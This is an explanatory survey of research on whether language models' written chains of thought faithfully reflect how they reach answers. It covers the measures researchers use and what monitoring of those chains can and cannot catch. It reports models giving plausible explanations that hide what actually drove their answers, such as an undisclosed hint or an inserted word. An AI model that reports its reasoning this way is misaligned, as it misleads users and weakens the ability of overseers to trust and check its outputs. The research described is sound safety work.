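# Faithfulness and explainability of language model reasoning, and whether they can improve without slowing capability progress

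## What do faithfulness and explainability mean for a language model's reasoning?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write out some reasoning before they answer a hard question, and most will explain an answer afterwards if a user asks. Faithfulness is the degree to which this written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Explainability is broader. It is the degree to which people can learn why a model gave an output, either from its text or from the computation inside it. A model can do badly on both and still write excellent prose, which is a problem for a doctor or engineer who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust the result. Researchers are working on methods to make the reasoning more faithful, and developers want to know whether these methods make models worse or delay them, since a company with competitors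 is unlikely to adopt a method that does either.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example. A model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and has to choose whether Jordan did it (A) to be helpful or (B) to take credit. The model picks A and explains that staying late seems generous. When the question is changed to say that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, the model switches to B. Nothing else in the question changed, so the added word caused the switch. The model's self-explanation, its own account of why it answered as it did, may or may not mention that word. If it still describes Jordan as generous, it gives the reader a reason that did not produce answer B.

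### How a model comes to write out its reasoning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. Generation is that loop and nothing more. (Cheah and colleagues make the software always take the likeliest token when they compare answers with and without the inserted word, so that a lucky draw cannot pass for an effect of the word.)

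A chain of thought is the text a model writes between receiving a question and giving its answer. Write $x$ for the question, $r_1, \dots, r_K$ for the reasoning steps, $a$ for the answer and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. As *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) sets it out, the model then samples the steps and the answer together, and the probability of the whole run factors in the usual way:

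$$p(r_{1:K}, a \mid x; \theta) = p(a \mid x, r_{1:K}; \theta)\,\prod_{k=1}^{K} p(r_k \mid x, r_{1:k-1}; \theta)$$

The first factor on the right allows the answer to depend on both the question and the reasoning, but doesn't require it to depend on the reasoning. The word "secretly" in the question could lead a model to answer B regardless of the several sentences of reasoning it writes first.

Researchers originally had models write these sentences to improve performance. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) found that models which struggled to add long integers or trace a program in one pass did much better when they wrote the intermediate results on a "scratchpad". *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) found that putting a few worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect on large models, with no extra training.

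This helps because of the structure of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and information only moves up through them. A result from a high layer can re-enter at the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads it on the next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the chain as working memory that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that without a chain, a transformer of constant depth and constant numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, roughly what very shallow circuits can compute. With $T$ steps of chain, it can solve anything a Boolean circuit of size $T$ can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with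 Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain which grows only with the logarithm of the input length adds little, while one that grows in proportion to the input gives real extra power on sequential problems.

The question about Jordan needs only one quick social judgement, which a model can make in a single pass. Researchers use the term "no-CoT capability" for what a model can solve without writing any intermediate steps ("CoT" is short for "chain of thought").

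At first, users got a model to write out a chain by prompting it, but developers later began to train models to do so. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which learned to use its chain through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded behaviour more probable. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes the simplest version of this training. The model R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a rule-based checker rewarded correct final answers and, to a small extent, correct format. Training then made the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on whether the final result is right, and nobody graded the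 reasoning. During training, accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains grew longer without being rewarded for length. Two years on, written reasoning is so integral to the leading models that in several of them, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, it cannot be switched off.

Rewarding a model only for correct final answers can help make its chain of thought faithful, but it can also make the chain harder to read. When a user prompts an ordinary chatbot to reason step by step, the chain is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. Korbak and colleagues point out that under a pure outcome reward, the chain only has to lead to a right answer, so it may contain things that training would have removed from the answer itself. But nothing rewards the chain for being readable. R1-Zero, for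 example, mixed English and Chinese within a single chain. For the later model R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which made the chains easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

A developer can go further and use process supervision, which trains a model on ratings of its individual reasoning steps. Korbak and colleagues warn that pressure to write steps that look right could make the chain of thought a worse record of how the model reaches its decisions. They also say process supervision might make models reason more safely, and they don't settle whether that benefit would outweigh the risk.

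Most users never see this text in its raw form. OpenAI hid o1's chains from the start, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep an untouched chain that it could monitor. It still hides the chains of its current models and offers an optional summary. Google also provides summaries of its models' raw thoughts. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, what users see is "never the raw chain of thought" but a summary written by a different model, and on the newer models even the summary is hidden unless the developer requests it. If a user asks one of these models the Jordan question and the summary omits "secretly", the user cannot tell whether the chain left the word out or the summariser dropped it. By contrast, users can see the full chain of models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in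 gpt-oss* explains how to handle the chain of its own open-weight models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses GLM-5.3-Flash as a comparison partly because that model exposes everything it writes.

### Faithful, or merely plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The judge would have been more wary of an obviously bad explanation. Jordan's case is similar. "People who finish a colleague's work often want recognition for it" is a good reason for choosing B, and a reader who didn't know about the inserted word would have no reason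 to suspect it.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process, they would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Showing that explanations help people do their jobs isn't enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, but the highlights would not show which words the system had used.

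Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, where earlier work had treated it as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it differs from what the model did. It is more useful to ask how faithful explanations are for a given model on a given kind of task, and one flipped answer about Jordan is very little evidence of that. Even the degree is hard to measure, because no one can observe the decision process directly. Researchers use proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, warns that conclusions drawn from them can vary across tasks and models.

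In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues use "faithful" more strictly, requiring that a chain also be sound, meaning that its steps follow correct standards of reasoning. That seems to put too much into one term. A model might treat any unusual adverb as a sign of bad motives, pick B on that basis, and write exactly that. Its report would be accurate even though its reasoning was bad. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition counts the report as faithful, which is more useful because someone looking for the model's mistakes would want that report.

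### Disclosure and reliance

Even the narrower definition covers two properties that papers often conflate under one name. The first is disclosure, which means that the text mentions what influenced the answer. The second is reliance, which means that the answer depends on the text, so that changing a step changes the answer. Cheah and colleagues call roughly these properties "explanatory faithfulness" and "causal faithfulness", and train only for the first.

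Disclosure and reliance are also tested differently. To test disclosure, an experimenter adds a word such as "secretly" to the question, checks whether the answer changes, and then looks for the word in the explanation. Cheah and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it mentions the word when the word changed the answer, or omits it when the word changed nothing. The second condition penalizes explanations that list every word of the question, which would never miss an influence but would be useless. To test reliance, the experimenter leaves the question alone and edits the chain of reasoning, for example by replacing "hiding the work suggests Jordan wanted the credit" with its opposite. The model then finishes from the edited chain, and the experimenter checks whether it still answers B.

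Either property can occur without the other. A model might settle on B as soon as it reads "secretly" and then write a chain that cites the word. That chain discloses the influence, but the answer would stay at B even if an experimenter rewrote the whole chain. Or the model might write "Jordan probably meant to present the report as Jordan's own work, so B", without mentioning the word. Removing that step may well change the answer back to A. In that case the model relies on its chain, but a reader does not learn that "secretly" prompted the reasoning.

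*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) puts this more formally. It models two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the chain and one that bypasses it, and sets three conditions for a faithful chain, which it treats as logically independent. The chain is sufficient if an observer could predict the answer from it alone, complete if the prompt adds almost no further information about the answer once the chain is known, and necessary if disturbing the chain changes the answer. Necessity is the same as reliance. Completeness is the closest of the three to disclosure, but the two differ. The chain about Jordan's own work could carry the full effect of "secretly" without ever naming it, so it could be complete and still fail a test that looks for the word.

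It also matters whether a model explains its answer before or after giving it. If the explanation comes afterwards, the answer cannot have relied on it, so the only question is whether the explanation discloses what led to the answer. Findings about after-the-fact explanations therefore need further argument before they can be applied to chains of thought, and vice versa.

### Reading the chain, and looking past it

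Legibility is how easily a person can follow the written reasoning, and it is separate from everything above. For example, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read because it mixed English and Chinese, but the model may still have relied on every line of it.

Monitorability is a more practical notion. It is how well a reader of the reasoning can predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour. This reader, called the monitor, can be a human but is usually another language model. In Jordan's case, the monitor would read the chain and judge whether the inserted word had changed the answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The chain may leave out the information, it may contain the information in a form that nobody can follow, or it may state plainly that "secretly" changed the answer and the monitor still gets it wrong.

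*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a chain of thought can be useful for this purpose without being faithful. If the model invents a reason for B but mentions in passing that Jordan hid the work, an attentive monitor has a clue. Monitoring requires less of the chain than explanation does, which is one reason safety researchers now treat monitorability as a separate target.

How far anyone can rely on a model's written reasoning depends on why the model writes it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish necessity from propensity. On a hard enough task, the model has to write out its reasoning to reach the answer, and by default it writes in language people can read. On an easy task, it writes out of habit, which further training can change. The question about Jordan is an easy task, so if the explanation mentions "secretly", that reflects propensity. Written reasoning is more reliable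 when the model needs it, though Korbak and colleagues add that even on hard tasks the model may leave some of the relevant reasoning unwritten. As models become able to do more without a chain of thought, more tasks become like the question about Jordan.

The remaining option is to examine the model's computation directly instead of relying on its text. Explainability also covers this approach, and many authors, including Jacovi and Goldberg, use the term interchangeably with "interpretability". Barez and colleagues describe a case that shows what the text can miss. Researchers used attribution graphs, which trace the internal steps that contribute to an output, to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table ("a number near 36 plus a number near 60") with other features that did addition. It got the sum right, but when a user asked how, it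 described a plausible procedure that differed from the one it had used.

Barez and colleagues want researchers to check written reasoning against internal evidence of this kind before calling a system interpretable, but many do not. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that build on chains of thought treat the chain as a way of making the model interpretable. The share was higher among papers on medicine (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27).

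### What would count as slowing capability progress

Faithfulness is one part of reliability. A model is reliable if its behaviour is consistent, robust, predictable and honest, which is different from scoring well on average. A method that improves reliability may reduce accuracy or require more computation or development time. Researchers call this an alignment tax. People who worry that such methods will "slow capability progress" can mean at least three different things.

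They may mean that the model gets weaker or more expensive to run. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, calls this a performance tax in his essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He measures both effects by how much extra computation the more reliable model needs to get back to its old score. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. A model trained to disclose words like "secretly" might get fewer such questions right, or get as many right with longer explanations. Either would count as a tax on Leike's scale, as would the small loss from DeepSeek's language reward. The tax can also be negative, when the extra training improves scores.

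Making a model more reliable may take research effort that could have gone into capability. Leike roughly estimates that the work on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model underneath it. He adds that most of that work would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. If so, the share should fall as models get more expensive, provided the old methods keep working. Leike doubts that they will once models do things people struggle to evaluate.

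Or they may mean that one developer falls behind its rivals. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes a system's performance, its cost and how soon it is ready, and shows that a system can be ahead on two of these and still lose. In a winner-take-all race to some threshold, a system that is twice as capable at half the price loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. Unlike the other two meanings, this one depends on what other developers do. A rule that delayed every laboratory equally would slow the whole field, but it need not make any laboratory fall behind its rivals.

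Evidence on one of these does not settle the others. A training method might not reduce accuracy but still occupy a team of engineers for a year while a competitor releases its product. A method can also lower some test scores and still produce a model that customers prefer. InstructGPT at first lost points on some standard tests of question answering and translation, though OpenAI mostly recovered them by mixing the original training data back in. According to Leike, most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to ordinary models of similar size, and in human evaluations its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

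## How is faithfulness measured, and do the measures agree?

We need to measure faithfulness before we can tell whether improving it slows capability progress. Researchers usually edit the written reasoning, add a hint or a word to the question, or alter the model's parameters, then see whether the answer changes. The results often disagree, sometimes because one test measures whether the answer relies on the written reasoning and another measures whether the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer, and sometimes because a test is flawed.

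### Editing the chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model's answers rely on its chain of thought by editing the chain in four ways. They used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they sampled 100 chains, most three to six sentences long.

They first truncated each chain after every sentence in turn and had the model answer from what was left. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the later sentences did not change it. The score is the area above the curve that shows how often these early answers match the final one, so a model that would have given the same answer without a chain scores 0. Algebra word problems, where the chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time, scored 0.44. Easy school science questions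 scored 0.02.

The experimenters also inserted mistakes into the chains. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model has to find the share of the whole population with at least four. In its original chain, the model multiplied the two percentages and got the correct answer, 7.2%. The experimenters then had another model change 24% to 20% in one sentence, and the first model continued from there. It calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and chose 4.67%. On this question, at least, the model was following its chain. Truncation and inserted mistakes ranked the eight sets of questions in almost the same order, and that order had little to do with how much the chain improved accuracy.

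The other two edits tested where the benefit of a chain comes from. Replacing the chain with a row of dots, which gives the model as many tokens to process but no content, did not raise accuracy. Having another model reword the chain, which preserves its content but changes its phrasing, left accuracy about the same. So the benefit seems to come from what the sentences mean.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) use an edit that takes fewer resources and works on commercial models. They delete one sentence of the model's reasoning at a time and count how often the answer changes (necessity), then show the model one sentence alone and count how often it still gives the same answer (sufficiency). Their score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency). On school mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 87.5% and a sufficiency of 1.7%, and scored 0.86. Kimi-K2.5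 had a necessity of 1.4% and scored almost zero.

Yet Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of these problems right without a chain and 96% with one. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the structure of its chain helps but the content does not. A simpler explanation is that the chain repeats itself, so the model can recover any one missing sentence from the others. If so, deleting single sentences will make a long, repetitive chain look unnecessary even when the model needs it.

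### Planting a hint in the question

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) uses what has become the usual procedure for testing disclosure. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, 300 from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models then answered the same questions with an added hint, such as a professor's opinion or a piece of metadata, that pointed to a particular wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young assumed the hint had influenced it. The disclosure rate is the share of these cases in which the chain acknowledged the hint.

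This procedure discards every case in which the model kept its original answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek, Sprejer and colleagues, 2025) found that these made up 67% to 76% of all cases, and that many models failed to mention the hint in them too. That omission may not be a fault, since a hint that changed nothing is arguably not one of the model's reasons. But a reader also wants to know about reasons that no experimenter planted, so Meek and colleagues have several strong models list the factors needed to solve each problem, and check how many the chain mentions. They call this verbosity and combine it with disclosure into a monitorability score.

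### Counting mentions that were not reasons

A model can also get a perfect disclosure rate without explaining anything. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of the test that inserts a random adjective or adverb instead of a hint. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B read that an older man was sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and had to judge whether the man was outdoors. It was 99.8% sure that the text left this open. Adding "greyish" before "building" made it 93.8% sure that he was outdoors, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping. Few people would have guessed that "greyish" mattered, so a test limited to words that people find suspicious would have missed its effect.

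Now imagine a model that answers at random and "explains" each answer by copying out the question. The copy always contains the inserted word, so the model's disclosure rate is 100%. Siegel and colleagues prove that this trick works on any dataset. Their remedy, called Phi-CCT, is the correlation between influence and mention over all the insertions, including those that changed nothing. Let $a$ count the insertions that changed the answer and appear in the explanation, $b$ those that appear but changed nothing, $c$ those that changed the answer but do not appear, and $d$ those that did neither. Then

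$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(b+d)(c+d)}}$$

Suppose an experimenter makes 100 insertions, with these results:

| | Word mentioned | Word not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Answer unchanged | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The disclosure rate uses only the top row and comes to 30/40, or 75%. Phi uses the whole table:

$$\phi = \frac{30 \cdot 45 - 15 \cdot 10}{\sqrt{45 \cdot 40 \cdot 60 \cdot 55}} = \frac{1200}{2437} \approx 0.49$$

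A second model mentions every inserted word. Its disclosure rate is 40/40, or 100%, but the numerator of Phi is 40 · 0 − 60 · 0 = 0. (The denominator is also zero, so Phi is strictly undefined here, but Cheah and colleagues treat it as zero.) A third model, for which Phi is defined, mentions nine in ten words whether they mattered or not, which is 36 of the influential words and 54 of the others. Its disclosure rate is 90%, well above the first model's, but its Phi is exactly zero because 36 · 6 = 54 · 4, so a reader learns nothing about the model's reasons from the words it mentions.

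*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), by the same four authors, proposed an earlier correlation test based on how much the model's probabilities shift. Companies do not always reveal those probabilities. Phi can be computed from the answers and explanations alone, and it accounts for 92% of the variance in the older score.

Phi has a weakness of its own. It depends on how often the insertions matter, which has more to do with the experimenter's choice of words than with the model's honesty. Write TPR for the share of influential words that the explanation mentions, FPR for the share of the other words that it mentions, and $k$ for the ratio of influential to other insertions. Siegel and colleagues derive

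$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(TPR - FPR)}{\sqrt{(TPR \cdot k + FPR)\,\big((1-TPR)\,k + (1-FPR)\big)}}$$

The first model in the example has a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.25, and scores 0.49. On one of the datasets that Siegel and colleagues used, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. A model with the same two rates would score about 0.13 on that dataset, though its explanations would be no worse. When influential words are rare, Phi also tends to give terse explanations higher scores, because most of the words an explanation could mention did not matter, and mentioning them lowers the score.

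Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a second score, F-AUROC. They ask the model for explanations of several lengths, plot TPR against FPR for each length, and take the area under the outline of the points. The score runs from 0.5, for explanations that carry no information, to 1. The first model would get 0.75 from its single point, no matter how rare the influential words were.

All these scores share some limitations. *The Probabilities Also Matter* acknowledges that its test inserts only single adjectives and adverbs, does not recognise synonyms, and ignores how an explanation uses a word. If the inserted word is "secretly", the test counts it as unmentioned when the model writes that Jordan acted "covertly", but as mentioned when the model writes that "secretly" is irrelevant. Siegel and colleagues add that inserting one word cannot reveal a reason that the question already gives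 in another form. If the question had already said that Jordan hid the work, adding "secretly" would probably have changed nothing, even if the model gave "hid" and "secretly" equal weight.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

Another approach measures simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers, preferably on altered questions. The reader can be a person or another model. Suppose the model explains that hiding the work suggests Jordan wanted the credit. A reader could then predict that the model would go back to answer A if Jordan had told everyone about staying late. If readers predict better with the explanation than without it, the explanation contains some information about the model.

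The altered questions matter because, as Zaman and Srivastava (2025) point out in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, an explanation may let an observer predict the model's answer and still leave out a hint that caused it. Suppose a hint leads the model to answer B instead of A, and its chain of thought argues for B without mentioning the hint. Any reader of that chain will predict B. The omission shows only when the experimenter removes the hint and the model returns to A while the reader still predicts B. Simulatability also depends on the reader. If a reader could have guessed the model's answers unaided, the explanation can add little, so scores from studies with different readers are hard to compare.

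### Erasing a step from the model

In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) object to editing the chain because the model can restore the deleted content. Deleting "people who hide their work often want the credit" from a chain does not remove it from the model's parameters, so the model may still use it. Their method, FUR, tries to remove it from the parameters.

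They split a chain into sentences. For each sentence they take a copy of the model and train it briefly to make the content words of that sentence less probable, changing only the part of the network in which earlier studies found that models store facts. The modified copy then answers the question directly, without a chain. Let $y$ be the original answer, $M$ the original model, $M^{(i)*}$ the copy with step $i$ erased, and $y^{(i)*}$ that copy's answer. One score records whether erasing any single step changes the answer, and the other records how much probability each step was contributing:

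$$\text{FF-HARD} = \mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, i : y^{(i)*} \neq y\big], \qquad \text{FF-SOFT}^{(i)} = p(y \mid M) - p(y \mid M^{(i)*})$$

Crude unlearning could change answers by damaging the model, so Tutek and colleagues check for damage. The unlearned copies gave the same answers as the original on about 95% or more of a held-out set of questions, and their MMLU scores fell by at most 0.3 points. Across four small models and four sets of questions, erasing a step changed the answer for 22% to 71% of chains.

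Tutek and colleagues also ran the inserted-mistake test on the same chains. FUR classified more chains as faithful than the inserted-mistake test did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. For LLaMA-3-8B on a set of science questions, FUR classified 40% of chains as faithful, compared with 16% for the inserted-mistake test. For Phi-3 on another set, FUR classified fewer chains as faithful, 22% compared with 50%.

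The two tests can differ this much because they measure different properties. FUR applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain, so it covers only questions on which the model did not need to write anything. It measures whether the text describes knowledge that the model uses even when it writes nothing, not whether the model relies on the written text. Tutek and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound, because a low score may mean that the unlearning missed its target or that the model had a second good route to the answer. When they had people rate how well each step supported the answer, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with FF-SOFT, so the steps that mattered to the model were mostly not the ones that people found convincing.

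### Following the information

Every test so far needs somebody to design an edit, a hint or an erasure. Jia and colleagues want measures that work on any task, and write their three conditions for a faithful chain in terms of the prompt $P$, the chain $C$ and the answer $A$:

- Sufficiency: $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- Completeness: $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- Necessity: changing $C$ changes $A$.

$H(A \mid C)$ is the entropy of the answer given the chain, which is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the chain. $I(P; A \mid C)$ is conditional mutual information, or how much of that uncertainty goes away when the observer also reads the prompt. By definition,

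$$I(P; A \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C)$$

Jia and colleagues call the three conditions logically independent, but this identity shows that they are not fully independent. Entropy here is never negative, so if the chain leaves no uncertainty about the answer, the prompt has nothing to add and the chain is complete. A chain that ends with "so the answer is B" therefore meets both conditions, even if something the chain never mentions produced the answer. Of the three conditions, only necessity could reveal that the model didn't use the chain to reach its answer, and testing for necessity requires an intervention.

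In practice Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency with a separate model, $q$, which reads the chain and predicts the answer. For the other two conditions they block parts of the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens, and compare the resulting answers. The comparison uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{KL}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid C)\big), \qquad \text{KL-Nec} = D_{KL}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big)$$

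KL-DE is large when hiding the prompt changes the answer a lot, which suggests that the model took a shortcut around the chain. KL-Nec is large when hiding the chain changes it a lot. The gradient versions hide nothing. They calculate how strongly a tiny change to each token $t$ would affect the loss on the answer, $\mathcal{L}_A$, where $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the vector that represents the token inside the model:

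$$g_t = \left\|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_A}{\partial \mathbf{e}_t}\right\|_2$$

Write $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$ for the sums of $g_t$ over the tokens of the prompt, the chain and the answer. Then

$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{G_P}{G_P + G_C + G_A}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}$$

The chain's share and the prompt's share are parts of one total, so when the chain's share rises, the prompt's usually falls, and the two are not independent measurements. Each share is also a sum over tokens, so a longer chain may score better just because it is longer.

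Jia and colleagues checked their measures on two models, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models acting as judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B higher, but KL-Nec ranked it lower, by a statistically significant margin. KL-DE also got the order wrong, and in a separate experiment its value was unstable when the model was nearly certain of its answer. Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is unreliable and use the gradient measures for the rest of their work.

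That conclusion may be premature, because the measures were judged against disclosure, while KL-Nec is supposed to measure reliance. A model that discloses more hints need not rely more on its chain of thought. KL-Nec could be biased, or the model that disclosed more could really have relied less on what it wrote. The gradient measures put the two models in the expected order, but this is not strong evidence for them, since a random ordering would do the same half the time.

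### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, make a more general objection. Most tests change an input and check whether the model's outputs are still consistent with each other, without examining its internal processes. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that this measures self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model might produce its answers and its explanations by separate processes whose outputs happen to agree.

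Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which comes somewhat closer to measuring the model's internal workings. It uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the input words based on how the output changes when different combinations of words are removed. CC-SHAP compares the values for the answer with those for the explanation and scores how well they match. If the word "secretly" received most of the credit for answer B but almost none for the explanation, the score would be low. Parcalabescu and Frank call CC-SHAP a test of self-consistency too. When they ran it alongside the older tests on 11 open models and five tasks, the tests gave widely different results on the same data.

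The objection weakens good results more than bad ones. If the word "secretly" changes an answer and the explanation attributes that answer to Jordan's generosity, the explanation has left out a cause, and we can know this without examining the model's internals. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because the experimenter tried only certain words, and the model may have mentioned them for reasons unrelated to how it decided. Examining the internals would not settle everything either. Parcalabescu and Frank admit that it is unclear how much the processes behind the answer and the explanation could differ before the explanation stopped being faithful.

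### Who decides what counts as a mention

Even when researchers agree on the test, they have to decide whether a given chain discloses the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, took 10,276 cases from the hint experiment in which the model had switched to the hinted answer, and classified all of them in three ways. A search for 38 patterns of wording, such as "the professor suggested", found disclosure in 74.4% of cases. The same search, with a panel of three language models to judge whatever it missed, found 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Young used to judge whether the chain treated the hint as a reason for the answer, found 69.7%. (The first figure needs some caution, because Young's own breakdown by type of hint implies about 82% for the search alone. The other two add up.)

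Most of the disagreement concerned hints that appealed to someone's opinion. For these hints, the search and panel found disclosure in 97.3% of cases, while Claude found it in 53.9%. The two methods disagreed on 885 cases, and Claude found no disclosure in 883 of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.06. For hints about how a grader would mark the answer, the two rates differed by no more than three percentage points.

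The pattern makes sense if a model writes that a professor favours B, works through the problem, and reaches B by what looks like an independent argument. The text then mentions the professor's opinion but leaves out that it decided the answer. That is enough for a monitor looking for signs of outside influence, but it misleads a user who wants to know why the model chose B.

The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Of the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B came first with the search and panel but seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with the search and panel and 74.8% with Claude. An earlier study by other researchers, using different prompts and another version of the model, had reported 39%. Young does not claim that any of the classifiers is correct, and recommends that researchers publish a range of rates. A disclosure rate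 means little without the instructions given to the classifier, and a difference between the rates in two papers may come from their classifiers.

### Testing the tests against people

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared several measures with human judgements on FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains from four models, 1,304 of which annotators had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. They scored each measure by AUROC, the chance that the measure rates a random unfaithful chain as more suspect than a random faithful one. Guessing gets 0.5.

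One measure removes a single step at a time and records how much the probability of the final answer changes. It scored 0.349, worse than guessing, because it tended to give higher faithfulness ratings to chains that people had labelled unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model which has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, so its answer barely changes, while a model that has put together a justification for a particular answer may have only the written steps to rely on. Similarly, Kimi-K2.5's answers stayed the same when almost any one sentence was removed.

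None of the computed measures clearly beat the crude rule of calling a chain unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong, which scored 0.696. The rule did well because 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful had led to wrong answers, but it is useless in practice because it requires knowing the right answer. Angdembay and colleagues then looked at right and wrong answers separately. Among right answers, some measures were moderately informative, though the step-removal measure still tended to rate unfaithful chains as more faithful. Among wrong answers, which most need checking, none was detectably better than guessing. The language model GPT-4o-mini judged the chains better, scoring 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones.

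The human labels are open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgements of faithfulness. The annotators may have responded to how plausible a chain was, and GPT-4o-mini may agree with them because it responds to the same features. This weakens the finding about wrong answers, because bad labels would make any measure look useless. The problem matters less for the backwards result on step removal, because Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in a second set of chains, labelled by whether a hint had changed the answer.

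### Leaving out the hint

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought is not necessarily unfaithful just because it doesn't mention the hint. A model's computation is spread over billions of operations, so any explanation a few sentences long has to leave things out. They argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as false.

They first repeated the usual test on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of chains failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then tested those failing chains in other ways. Replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many of the settings, and in as many as 60% in one. The unlearning test found a step that mattered in at least half of the failing Llama-3.2-3B chains it could evaluate. Causal mediation analysis, which separates a hint's effect through the chain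 from its direct effect, also gave evidence that part of a hint's influence can pass through a chain that never mentions it.

These results show that a model can rely on a chain that doesn't disclose the hint, but not that such a chain is a good explanation. If a professor's opinion leads a model to argue for B, and the argument then leads it to answer B, the argument was a real part of the process. But a reader of the chain can't tell that the model would have argued for a different answer if the professor had favored it.

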